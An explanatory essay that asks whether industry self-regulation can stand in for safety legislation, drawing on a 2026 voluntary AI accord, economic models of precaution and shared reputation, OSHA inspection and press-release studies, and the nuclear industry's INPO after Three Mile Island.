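# Can an industry's self-regulation replace legislation after a public safety scandal?

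## Why an industry might police itself after an accident

In September 2026 six US companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three binding AI safety bills now before Congress. Governments have already had to ask whether voluntary commitments can replace legislation, following accidents in nuclear power, offshore oil, chemicals, electricity, aviation and rail.

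Self-regulation means that a firm or industry sets and enforces its own safety rules without a law requiring it to. A single firm can do this. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so on 28 September 2026, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. OpenAI and most of the accord's other signatories are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An industry can also regulate itself through a trade association. The body now called the American Chemistry Council did this in 1989 with Responsible Care, which commits member companies to a code of environmental and safety practice.

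Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces the rules, but the law provides its powers and oversight. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA, the body that polices US stockbrokers. Under statutory regulation, a law or an agency acting under one sets the safety duties, and a public body enforces them. After a Southwest Airlines jet lost five feet of its outer skin in flight in 2011, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) describes the directive, which required every airline flying certain aircraft models to inspect them in detail at 30,000 flight cycles and every 500 cycles after that.

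### What a firm stands to lose

When President Trump announced the voluntary AI accord, he argued for relying on the companies by telling reporters, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

After a bad accident, customers leave, investors mark down the shares, victims sue and insurers raise their premiums. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, adds some less visible effects: protests make permits harder to get, good staff leave, and managers deal with the scandal instead of running the business. Lenox sees the prospect of a new law as the most obvious pressure, which firms hope to prevent by showing legislators that they can police themselves. Lenox puts little weight on conscience, because a manager who spends heavily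 on safety for no return will tend to be ousted by impatient shareholders or lose the market to cheaper rivals.

Companies say much the same to their own investors. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures. It said this could lead to safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to its reputation, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

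### When a precaution pays

*Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) models when such losses are enough to make a firm take a precaution. It compares the cost of the precaution (C) with the probability of an accident (P), the harm to society if one happens (H) and the amount the firm expects to pay (L). In the model, the precaution removes the risk entirely, so a firm that considers only its own liability buys it when P × L is greater than C, while society gains whenever P × H is greater than C. If a precaution only lowers the risk, the fall in probability replaces P.

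An imaginary chemical plant has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year. Better valves and more inspectors would cut that to 1%, at a cost of $5 million a year. An accident would cost the owner $300 million in damages, repairs and lost sales. Total losses, including the owner's, would be $1 billion.

The precaution costs $5 million and saves the owner 1% of $300 million, or $3 million in an average year, so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will skip it. It saves society 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, which is twice its cost. The same manager would buy an equally effective precaution for less than $3 million without a law requiring it, and plenty of everyday safety measures probably fall in that range. Precautions that cost between $3 million and $10 million are the problem, because they save society more than they cost but save the owner less.

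Baniak and Grajzl give several reasons why the owner's loss would be so much smaller than society's. The law may cap damages, many victims never sue, and some of those who do sue lose. A firm can also go bankrupt, which matters most for the worst accidents. A company with $300 million in assets loses the same $300 million in a $1 billion disaster as in a $10 billion one, so the prospect of the bigger disaster gives it no extra reason to take care.

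Insurance narrows the gap only if an insurer will write the policy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either.

A precaution can also cost much more than the price of the equipment, because for a company racing competitors the main cost is often delay. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reads this as the tension critics have warned about. That seems right in terms of the example, since competition raises C and leaves H unchanged.

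### Ten firms with one reputation

Outsiders often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, and they blame the industry for what one member did. Firms in an industry therefore have a shared reputation, which researchers call a "reputation commons", and one firm's accident harms the others. Baniak and Grajzl mention an *E. coli* outbreak that began at a single farm and cut sales of bagged spinach across the United States, and a salmonella finding at one pistachio supplier in 2009 that proved expensive for all the others. Anthropic sees itself as exposed in the same way. Ortutay notes that the company warns in its filing of a serious incident involving any frontier AI, including one that its own models did not cause.

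Shared reputation gives firms a reason to watch one another, as Trump expected the accord's signatories to do, but it does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the plant's owner has nine rivals, each with an identical plant, and $450 million of the $1 billion loss falls on them, $50 million apiece. The valves at one plant still save its owner $3 million a year, but they now also save each rival $500,000. Together the ten firms gain $7.5 million from a $5 million precaution, so all ten would be better off if all ten bought it.

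But each firm has to decide for itself whether to buy the precaution. The table shows one firm's average yearly gain or loss, in millions of dollars, relative to the case where nobody buys it.

| | The other nine buy it | The other nine do not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm buys it | +2.5 | −2.0 |
| This firm does not | +4.5 | 0 |

The firm comes out $2 million ahead by not paying, whatever the others do. This is free riding, which means benefiting from an industry's good name without paying for the safety that earns it. Firms can also free ride on efforts to head off a law, because if the industry's good behaviour persuades Congress to drop a bill, even a firm that did nothing avoids the new law.

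A scheme can survive some free riding. Suppose six of the ten firms agree to buy the precaution on condition that all six do. Each spends $5 million and saves $5.5 million, of which $3 million comes from its own valves and $2.5 million from the other five firms' valves. The remaining four pay nothing and gain $3 million each. But if one of the six left, the other five would only break even and the agreement would probably collapse, so each has a reason to stay. Lenox cites theoretical work along these lines and argues that the firms that sustain such schemes tend to be the large ones, which have the most to lose from the industry's disgrace.

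Baniak and Grajzl work through the general case. A firm's accident also damages its own share of the industry's good name (in the example, that damage sits inside the $300 million). Write R(m) for the reputational loss that each firm can expect when m firms go without the precaution. A firm then buys the precaution if

C < P × L + [R(m+1) − R(m)],

where m counts the other firms that go without. If the term in brackets is large enough, every firm takes care unprompted, and if it is very small, none does. In between, identical firms can split into payers and non-payers, provided that each further accident hurts the industry more than the one before. The reason is that every firm that takes care makes a pile-up of accidents less likely, which weakens the case for the next firm to bother. Baniak and Grajzl also show that shared reputation can push firms into precautions that cost more than they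 are worth to society, so a stronger effect is not always a better one.

Even a perfectly run trade association would not make every precaution that benefits the public worthwhile for the industry. Each plant's precaution saves the ten firms together $7.5 million a year and saves society $10 million. If the precaution costs $9 million a year, it is worthwhile for society but not for the industry.

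Most trade associations work imperfectly, partly because of which companies join them. A company with a poor safety record can still cite its membership of a safety scheme in court as evidence that it was not wilfully negligent. Suppose membership reduces an owner's loss after an accident from $300 million to $250 million, and costs $1.5 million a year in dues and paperwork. The owner of the plant with a 2% risk stays out, because the protection is worth only $1 million a year. The owner of an ageing plant with a 6% risk that would be very expensive to reduce joins, because the protection is worth $3 million a year. If the scheme never expels anyone, that owner can remain a member without making the plant any safer.

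Economists call this adverse selection. A related problem, moral hazard, affects firms after they have joined. A member now has $250 million at stake instead of $300 million, so the valves save it $2.5 million a year instead of $3 million, and the scheme has slightly weakened the case for buying them. Lenox found signs of both problems in the early years of Responsible Care, and concludes that a scheme has to check its members and expel those that fall short.

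Trade associations find it hard to police their members. Lenox contrasts them with lobster fishermen in New England, some of whom cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. A trade association has no punishment that direct. Antitrust law stops its members from organising a boycott, fines are legally risky, and a company that dislikes its punishment can resign. The association also depends on its members' support, which discourages it from expelling them.

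### The case against statute

A law binds firms that would never join a voluntary scheme. It can also create a government backstop, a public body that can step in, fine firms or shut them down if self-regulation fails. But regulators have failings too, and the most basic is a lack of knowledge. *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections* (Kidd, 2022) argues that officials cannot learn enough about a complicated industry to write good rules for it, and that people inside the industry are somewhat better placed to do so and quicker to adjust. Kidd does not conclude that industries should be left alone, because firms that write their own rules are more likely to use them to keep newcomers out. The choice depends on the trade-offs in each case.

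Kidd also complains that advocates of regulation rarely explain why lawsuits could not do the job. One answer, from the worked example, is that lawsuits work only through the firm's own loss, which can be far too small. Kidd accepts something close to this for events that are both very rare and very destructive. Rules in advance may be the only remedy for these, because the threat of a lawsuit deters them poorly and no payment makes the victims whole. Kidd also fairly warns that once "catastrophic risk" is reason enough to regulate, people will attach the label to whatever they already wanted to regulate.

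Statutes are also slow. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues judge the strongest of the three bills before Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. OpenAI was able to halt its rollout in September without waiting for legislation.

Regulators can also be captured, meaning they become so close to the industry they oversee that they end up serving it. Reiss recounts how an FAA inspector apparently warned as early as 2003 of cracks in Southwest Airlines planes. Nothing happened, because the agency's principal maintenance inspector was close to the airline's management, and FAA staff even tipped the airline off about coming inspections. Reiss still thinks the word "capture" is harmful, because it hides the benefits that closeness can bring. Companies usually have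 information that nobody else has, and they share it more readily with a regulator they trust.

The risk that an industry will capture its regulator is a weaker argument for self-regulation than it seems, because a trade association already answers to its industry by design. The industry's greater knowledge is a better argument, but it supports supervised self-regulation at least as well, since the industry's experts still write the rules, under a public agency's oversight.

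### Four questions for each case

Whether self-regulation works depends on how much of the loss from an accident falls on the firm, how closely the firm's reputation is tied to its rivals', and whether anyone can punish firms that cheat. These conditions differ between industries, so the reasoning above cannot settle the question. The evidence has to come from what industries did after their accidents, and four questions help in interpreting it.

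1. Did practice change? A signature on a code is not a change in practice. New equipment is, and so is a cancelled launch.
2. Did outcomes improve? This is harder to judge than it seems, because disasters are rare. Ten plants that each run a 2% yearly risk have better than a one-in-three chance of getting through five years without a single accident, even if nobody has touched a valve.
3. Would they have improved anyway? Fatal accidents on commercial flights have become far rarer since the 1960s, and since 1975 the FAA has let airlines report many of their own safety problems without penalty. Reiss, who favours the arrangement, still declines to credit it with the decline, because too many other things changed as well. A comparison with firms outside a scheme is better evidence than a falling trend.
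4. Was a law, or the threat of one, present? Firms often tighten up while legislators are drafting a bill. If they do, their good conduct is partly evidence of what the bill achieved, and it cannot show how they would have behaved with no bill in prospect.

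## Whether accidents and bad publicity make firms safer

If a firm's reputation is valuable, carelessness should cost the firm more than fines, damages and repairs. Economists often estimate this extra cost from share prices, because investors will pay less for a company if they expect it to lose customers or staff. The economists subtract legal costs from the fall in the company's market value and attribute the rest to lost reputation.

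### What polluters lose

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, made this calculation for companies that broke environmental rules. They collected 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and could document the fines for 148 of them, according to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the same title. For each violation they measured the abnormal return, which is how far the company's shares moved beyond what the wider market would predict, over two days around the first press report.

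Suppose a company worth $2 billion loses 1% of its value, or $20 million, in those two days while the market doesn't move. If investors expect fines, damages and clean-up to cost $19 million, only $1 million of the loss can be attributed to reputation.

Karpoff and colleagues found that share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the loss in market value was about as large as the legal penalties, and companies with heavier penalties lost more. They conclude that companies are disciplined mostly by the law and little by reputation.

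This weakens the argument that companies will be careful because they have so much to lose. If the imaginary chemical plant resembles the companies in the study, its owner would lose much of the $300 million only because courts and regulators can make the owner pay it, so without the law the owner would have less reason to take care.

Pollution may be an unusually weak test of whether a damaged reputation hurts a firm, though. People who live downriver of a factory mostly do not buy from it, and its customers get the same product as before. A company whose carelessness hurts its own customers could fare worse.

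Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original analysis and confirmed its result, then ran it again on more recent violations. Share prices fell less in the newer data, and the average reputational loss was again too small to distinguish from zero. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the check was not fully independent. A few companies could also have lost a great deal even though the average was near zero.

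Even so, the law may not have been working well. In an earlier working paper, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) tried to explain why some violators paid much more than others and mostly failed. Company size made no significant difference, and they describe the penalties as highly variable and unpredictable. A manager deciding whether to buy better valves would struggle to estimate the expected fine.

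### What airlines lose

Plane crashes should be a better test, because the victims are customers and the news spreads widely. Insurers cover most of an airline's direct costs after a crash, but airlines cannot insure against losing passengers afterwards. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, therefore estimated how far demand fell below its expected level after accidents. They found little or no effect before the US government deregulated the airlines, and only weak signs of a reaction to later crashes.

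The airlines' share prices fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average loss in that study as $4.5 million. They put the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or roughly $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. Even if a life is valued at only $1 million, the shareholders' average loss is less than a twentieth of the $100 million that a crash killing 100 people costs society, not counting the aircraft.

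A penalty on that scale would justify spending on very few precautions. Airlines took many more than that, so most of their precautions must have had other causes, which may include federal safety rules and pilots' concern for their own safety. These crashes also happened before passengers could look up an airline's record on a phone, so today's customers may react more strongly.

Aircraft manufacturers seem to lose more than airlines do, at least when people suspect that the aircraft was to blame. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, studied fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure and found that the manufacturer lost $21.3 million on average. Chalk tried to separate the costs of regulation and lawsuits from those imposed by the market, and concluded that the law could not account for the whole loss.

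There are two plausible reasons for the difference. First, a structural failure is bad news about every aircraft of the same design, whereas a crash in a thunderstorm may reveal little about the airline. Second, a manufacturer's customers are airlines, which, unlike a passenger choosing between two flights, employ engineers who can judge the problem and can order from another manufacturer next time.

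A falling share price also may not lead managers to improve safety. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large movements in airline shares after accidents, but they attribute these to investors using the shares for short-term trading. In their view, the losses give airlines no direct motive to improve safety. Savage adds, in a separate chapter on airline competition, that safety is arguably the most important quality an airline offers, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly. If no airline advertises its safety record, a safer one will find it hard to win customers that way.

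### A bad year and the year after it

Share prices can at best show what a firm has reason to fear. Injury counts will fall after an accident even when nobody has changed anything, so the obvious method of comparing counts from before and after can't establish on its own whether firms have become safer.

If 1,000 identical factories each average five injuries a year, about 30 of them will have ten or more in any given year through bad luck alone. Those 30 are no more dangerous than the rest, so they will average about five the next year, a fall of at least half. If all 30 owners had hired safety consultants after the bad year, or a government had sent inspectors, either measure would appear to have halved the number of injuries.

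Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Real factories differ, and some of the 30 would be dangerous, so the numbers would fall only part of the way back. But the effect still matters in real data. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012), testimony to a US House subcommittee, cites research showing that a workplace's injury rate usually drops soon after a big spike, such as one caused by a serious accident.

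The same error can arise in judging industries, because they tend to adopt safety codes just after a disaster, when the next few years would probably be quieter anyway. A fair test would compare firms that reformed with similar firms that had an equally bad year and did not reform.

Another weakness of injury counts is that firms usually do the counting. In the late 1980s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that sets and enforces workplace safety rules, imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor records. Levine notes that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, presumably because the plants began recording injuries they had previously left out. A firm that polices itself can do the reverse and lower its reported injury rate by recording fewer injuries.

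OSHA reports that workplaces in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise good safety management, have injury rates far below their industry's average. Levine points out that workplaces must have a below-average injury rate to join and stay in. The low rates therefore don't show by themselves that the programs make workplaces safer.

Levine shows how misleading this can be by imagining that 100 firms with average injury rates all adopt the programme's methods, and that the methods are useless. After two years, chance will have left some firms with below-average injury rates, some with above-average rates, and some where they started. Only the firms with below-average rates can join the programme. An evaluator who looked only at members would see firms that adopted the methods, improved, and now have lower injury rates than their industry. To find out whether the methods work, the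 evaluator would also have to find the firms that tried them and failed to qualify.

### Inspectors sent at random

The best way around these problems is to choose at random which firms get the treatment. California's workplace regulator, Cal/OSHA, did something close to this between 1996 and 2006, when it randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in a *Science* paper with the same title as the testimony, compared 409 of these firms with 409 that had no such inspection. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees. The researchers matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region that was as close as possible in size. They used workers' compensation claims so that they didn't have to rely on the firms' own injury logs.

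The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury claim costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They detected no harm to jobs, payroll or sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Levine told Congress that this was "gold standard" evidence. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) also treats the study as randomised, and contrasts it with ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces, which can be highly inaccurate. But the Department of Labor's review of the study rates the causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they chose comparison firms by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on the list, and a few of the skipped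 firms may have ended up in the comparison group.

The lower rating seems right on methodological grounds. Still, the two groups had similar injury records and trends before the inspections, so it is hard to see what else would have made them differ afterwards.

On Levine's figures, an inspection saved the average firm and its insurer about $33,000 in compensation costs over five years. Levine raises this to between $98,000 and $197,000 by applying a multiplier for indirect costs such as lost production, but the multiplier comes from an insurer's survey of executives and is very rough. In the chemical plant example, the owner buys any precaution that pays for itself, with no need for a law, but some of these Californian firms had apparently failed to do so before they were inspected.

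One explanation is that the firms had overlooked cheap precautions. Levine suggests that inspectors may have helped by supplying information or drawing attention to safety, as well as by making firms fix violations. If information was the main benefit, an industry's own inspectors could provide it too, which would favour self-regulation. Alternatively, the precautions may not have been so cheap. A few thousand dollars spent on machine guards would not show up in a firm's sales figures, and insurers received part of the savings.

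The study covers ordinary injuries at small firms under one regulator. Preventing falls and burns does not necessarily make an explosion less likely, and industries usually promise reform in response to disasters.

### One press release, 210 inspections

OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016, which covered less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under their rules. Publicity can reach many more workplaces. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as it did with one press release about a violator.

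In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably not much worse than one with a $39,000 penalty, but it was much more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so managers could not aim to stay just below it, and which side a workplace near the cutoff fell on was close to random. Economists call a comparison of workplaces just above and just below such a cutoff a regression discontinuity.

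In the 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson looked mainly at neighbours, meaning other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Regional offices did not strictly follow the penalty cutoff for press releases, so a penalty just over it raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Neighbours of workplaces just over the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections. If press releases caused that whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations (0.45 ÷ 0.26), a 73% fall from the average of 2.36 among neighbours of workplaces just under the cutoff. The improvement appeared at once and was still there three years later.

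Several checks support the result. Johnson found no effect when he repeated the analysis with arbitrary cutoffs at other penalty amounts. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, even if they were nearby. Before 2009, an effect appeared at $40,000 only in the two regions that already used that cutoff.

The figure of 210 is less certain than the finding behind it. The draft put the number at "at least 40" because it counted only workplaces within five kilometres. The effect reaches as far as 50 kilometres, and in a 2022 talk, also called *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson estimated that workplaces within that distance improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected them all. So the number of inspections that a press release replaces depends heavily on the radius used. It also depends on how much an inspection reduces violations, and estimates in the earlier research that Johnson cites range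 from 28% to 48% fewer at the next visit.

To check whether injuries fell as well as violations, Johnson counted the inspections that OSHA opened after a death or after an accident that put at least three workers in hospital. In the draft, groups of neighbours near a workplace just over the threshold for a press release had 0.13 fewer of these inspections over three years, which is 47% of the average for the comparison groups. That looks too large, because dividing by 0.26 as before would mean that one press release prevented about 0.5 serious accidents, when the average comparison group had fewer than 0.3 to begin with. Such accidents are rare and the estimate is imprecise, so the safest reading is that serious injuries fell by some smaller amount.

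### Who acts on bad publicity

Managers who read about a neighbour's penalty might improve safety because they worry about their reputation, or because they realise that OSHA is active in the area. Johnson tested the second explanation in two ways. If managers were learning what inspectors look for, they should have fixed the violations in the press release first, but other violations fell at least as much. Workplaces that OSHA had named also improved more than workplaces that had been inspected and given nearly the same penalty without publicity, although both groups already knew that OSHA was active. Johnson calls this second result only suggestive because the sample was small.

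Workplaces improved substantially in areas with strong unions and showed no improvement in areas with weak ones, whether Johnson measured union strength by state law or by the share of workers in unions. Johnson argues that workers who learn about a hazard can demand safer conditions or higher pay only if they have some bargaining power. The effect was also larger where local newspapers were strong.

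Business customers can apply pressure too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release listed its violations. It also quotes Johnson, who said a former head of OSHA had heard from company lawyers that their clients feared the press releases more than the fines.

In the work on pollution, reputation hardly mattered, but the victims there were in a very different position from workers. Workers deal with their employer every day and can cause it trouble, while people who live near a polluted river often have no such power over the polluter. Airline passengers could in principle switch airlines, but they have little idea which is safer. Reputation seems to protect people who know about the danger and can penalise the firm for it. There are exceptions. Johnson cites evidence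 that BP's margins and sales volumes fell in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, though most of its customers had not been harmed.

The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that unions and local newspapers have both declined, which could also weaken the effect of the press releases. Johnson suggested in an interview for the article that social media might take over part of the unions' and newspapers' role, since workers at companies such as Google already used it to publicise bad practices.

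Johnson's result does not prove that reputation can replace regulation, because the press releases were a product of regulation. OSHA's inspectors had found violations of legal standards and imposed a penalty before the agency published the details. An industry could try to do the same by sending its own inspectors and naming the members that fail, but it would need those members to let the inspectors in and accept the publicity.

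Andrew King, who has studied self-regulation in several industries, writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective schemes have a weak hold over their members, so they rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline them. The more successful schemes often have outsiders check compliance.

Punishment may matter even when a public agency does the checking. Johnson cites Shimshack and Ward's 2005 study of US Environmental Protection Agency inspections. Inspections that ended in a fine substantially lowered the statewide violation rate, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. An industry inspector who can only give advice may therefore achieve less than Cal/OSHA's inspectors did.

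## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The US nuclear power industry has had its own inspectors since 1979. They work for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the electricity companies founded and pay for. No law created INPO, and it cannot fine a power plant or close one. Yet Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, call it a major factor in the industry's safety improvements and suggest looking into a similar body for banks.

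The companies also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors and can shut them down. INPO and the NRC have both overseen every commercial plant since 1980, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused.

### A stuck valve

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that the instruments did not clearly show the operators what was wrong. The operators misread the problem and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and later studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident, but about 144,000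 people left their homes over five days.

According to Devanney, a nuclear power blogger and fierce critic of the NRC, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had suffered essentially the same failure 18 months earlier. A shift supervisor there worked out what was happening and prevented any damage, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island. Walker and Wellock agree that similar malfunctions had happened elsewhere and that nobody had collected the information or passed it on.

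President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate the accident. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the commission found that the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, had trained its control-room staff to the NRC's standards, but that those standards were "shallow". The commission also criticised the NRC's uncertain handling of the emergency. The NRC proposed to fine the company $155,000, the most the law allowed. The accident cost billions of dollars in plant losses, clean-up and litigation, so the fine added almost nothing to what an operator already stood to lose.

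The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recommended strict government standards. It also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", because a company can meet every regulation and still be unsafe, as Metropolitan Edison's training had shown. It suggested that INPO, which the companies were already setting up, might do this. The commission wanted self-regulation as well as statutory regulation, and wanted the government to refuse a licence to any company that could not show it was competent to run a plant.

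### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO visits each plant about every two years, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Each team has 15 to 20 members, some from other companies' senior reactor operator ranks. They assess the plant against criteria that INPO and the industry write together, which often go beyond the NRC's rules. They watch the control-room crew work through simulator exercises, look at maintenance and radiation protection, and judge how well the managers run the plant.

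After inspecting a plant, INPO briefs the company's chief executive in person, with the company's managers in the room. It grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). The company promises a specific response to each criticism, and the next inspection team checks whether it kept its promises.

Once a year the chief executives of all the companies meet behind closed doors, and INPO's president shows them everyone's grades. One executive called this "management by embarrassment" in Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the industry based on well over a hundred interviews. The companies with the best plants get praise and a plaque, the executive said, but by the time the slides reach the worst grades, the fours and fives, "those guys are feeling rather uneasy to say the least".

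INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst plants. Rees read dozens of them and found them so tactful that the inspectors were evidently softening their criticism, because chief executives were nervous about blunt reports circulating. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, told the commission investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill that the change had made discussions more candid.

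INPO works in almost the opposite way to the press releases that Johnson studied, which worked best where unions and local newspapers were strong. INPO needs neither, because it relies on a few dozen executives who know one another and dislike being seen to fail. The drawback is that the public has to take INPO's word for how the plants are doing. The NRC is in a better position, because INPO encourages plants to let NRC staff read the reports on site. If INPO finds a defect that federal rules require the company to report, it also has to make sure that somebody reports it.

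INPO also has a role in training, which was the weak point at Three Mile Island. An accrediting board reviews each plant's training programmes every four years and can put them on probation or withdraw their accreditation. INPO convenes the board but does not control its decisions, and no more than two of its five sitting members may come from the electricity companies. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, describes accreditation as something INPO does for the NRC, so this arrangement comes close to supervised self-regulation.

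Nuclear companies trained their staff more after Three Mile Island. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, while the number of reactors grew by only about two-thirds. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also demanding better training during this period, so the increase cannot be attributed solely to the industry's own regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

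If a company ignores INPO's criticism, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never done so by 2007, but suspension would make it hard for the company to get insurance. The industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, already reads INPO's reports on its members. Wallace (2011), a former senior executive at a nuclear company, writes in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that a plant's grade affects both its premium and its coverage. Lenox complained that trade associations have no direct way to punish a member, but insurance gives INPO something close to one.

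### Paying for one another's accidents

Nuclear companies also share liability for accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that limits what operators must pay the public. Each operator buys private liability insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, every operator in the country owes a share of the rest, up to a cap. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the total coverage the Act then required at about $660 million.

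In a hypothetical example, 100 reactors each have $100 million of private insurance, and their operators owe up to $5 million per reactor after an accident at any of them. If an accident at one reactor does $400 million of damage to the surrounding area, that reactor's insurer pays the first $100 million, and the operators pay $3 million per reactor to cover the remaining $300 million. If the damage is $2 billion, the operators pay the full $5 million per reactor. Together with the insurance, this covers $600 million, and the operators owe nothing toward the remaining $1.4 billion.

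Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and thinks it is why the companies founded INPO. But the operator that had the accident pays the same levy as the other 99. Heyes, an economist, argues that the Act has largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside the plant. In the earlier chemical plant example, a law like this would move part of the owner's loss onto its rivals, giving them more reason to watch the owner and the owner less reason to buy the valves.

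The companies probably had bigger worries than the levy. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, so companies that had nothing to do with the accident could not start up their new plants. The industry founded INPO during this freeze. Wallace says that companies cancelled about 100 planned reactors after the accident, but the accident cannot have been the only cause, since orders for new reactors had already dried up in 1978.

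Taylor and Wolak add that a country can get its electricity from other sources, so a government could close every nuclear plant after a bad enough accident, whereas they say governments tend to regard banks as essential. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", the idea behind the title of Rees's book. The nuclear industry is an extreme case of shared reputation, but some of the harm reached the other companies only because there was a regulator, the NRC, to freeze licences.

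### Peach Bottom

In the 1980s Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) found that the plant's managers were unwilling to enforce proper standards and that head office gave little support for change. A year later they again found serious problems. INPO's president sent the chief executive a stern letter and met him privately, but the next inspection still found many faults. INPO then set up an industry panel, which harshly criticized the company's senior management. The board pushed the top managers into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

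Taylor and Wolak take this account from Rees and use it to show that INPO can enforce its recommendations on a company that resists. They do not mention that INPO's warnings had achieved little until the NRC shut the plant down. The shutdown probably influenced the board more than INPO's letters had, because a closed plant earns nothing.

The NRC's milder measures had not worked either. *Peach Bottom Chronology*, a timeline by the local watchdog group TMIA, records a $40,000 fine over a valve in June 1983 and several violation notices over the next four years. A company that owned two large reactors could easily afford the fine without changing how it operated.

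INPO still deserves some of the credit. The panel identified senior management as the problem, and a shutdown order alone might have led to repairs under the same managers. Taylor and Wolak also say that INPO has pressed companies several times to close a plant, delay a restart or replace managers. But at Peach Bottom, INPO had already tried inspections, a letter and a private meeting, and a panel seems unlikely to have succeeded if the plant had still been making money.

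### The corroded lid at Davis-Besse

Lessons from a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident. In 2002, the same plant was found to have corrosion damage in the steel lid of its reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

INPO's 2007 report says that reactors of this type, whose cooling water contains boric acid, had suffered several notable leaks since the early 1980s. Some of the leaks had corroded parts that hold the cooling water under pressure, and both INPO and the NRC had increased their oversight as a result. Inspectors from both organizations still missed a severe case of the problem.

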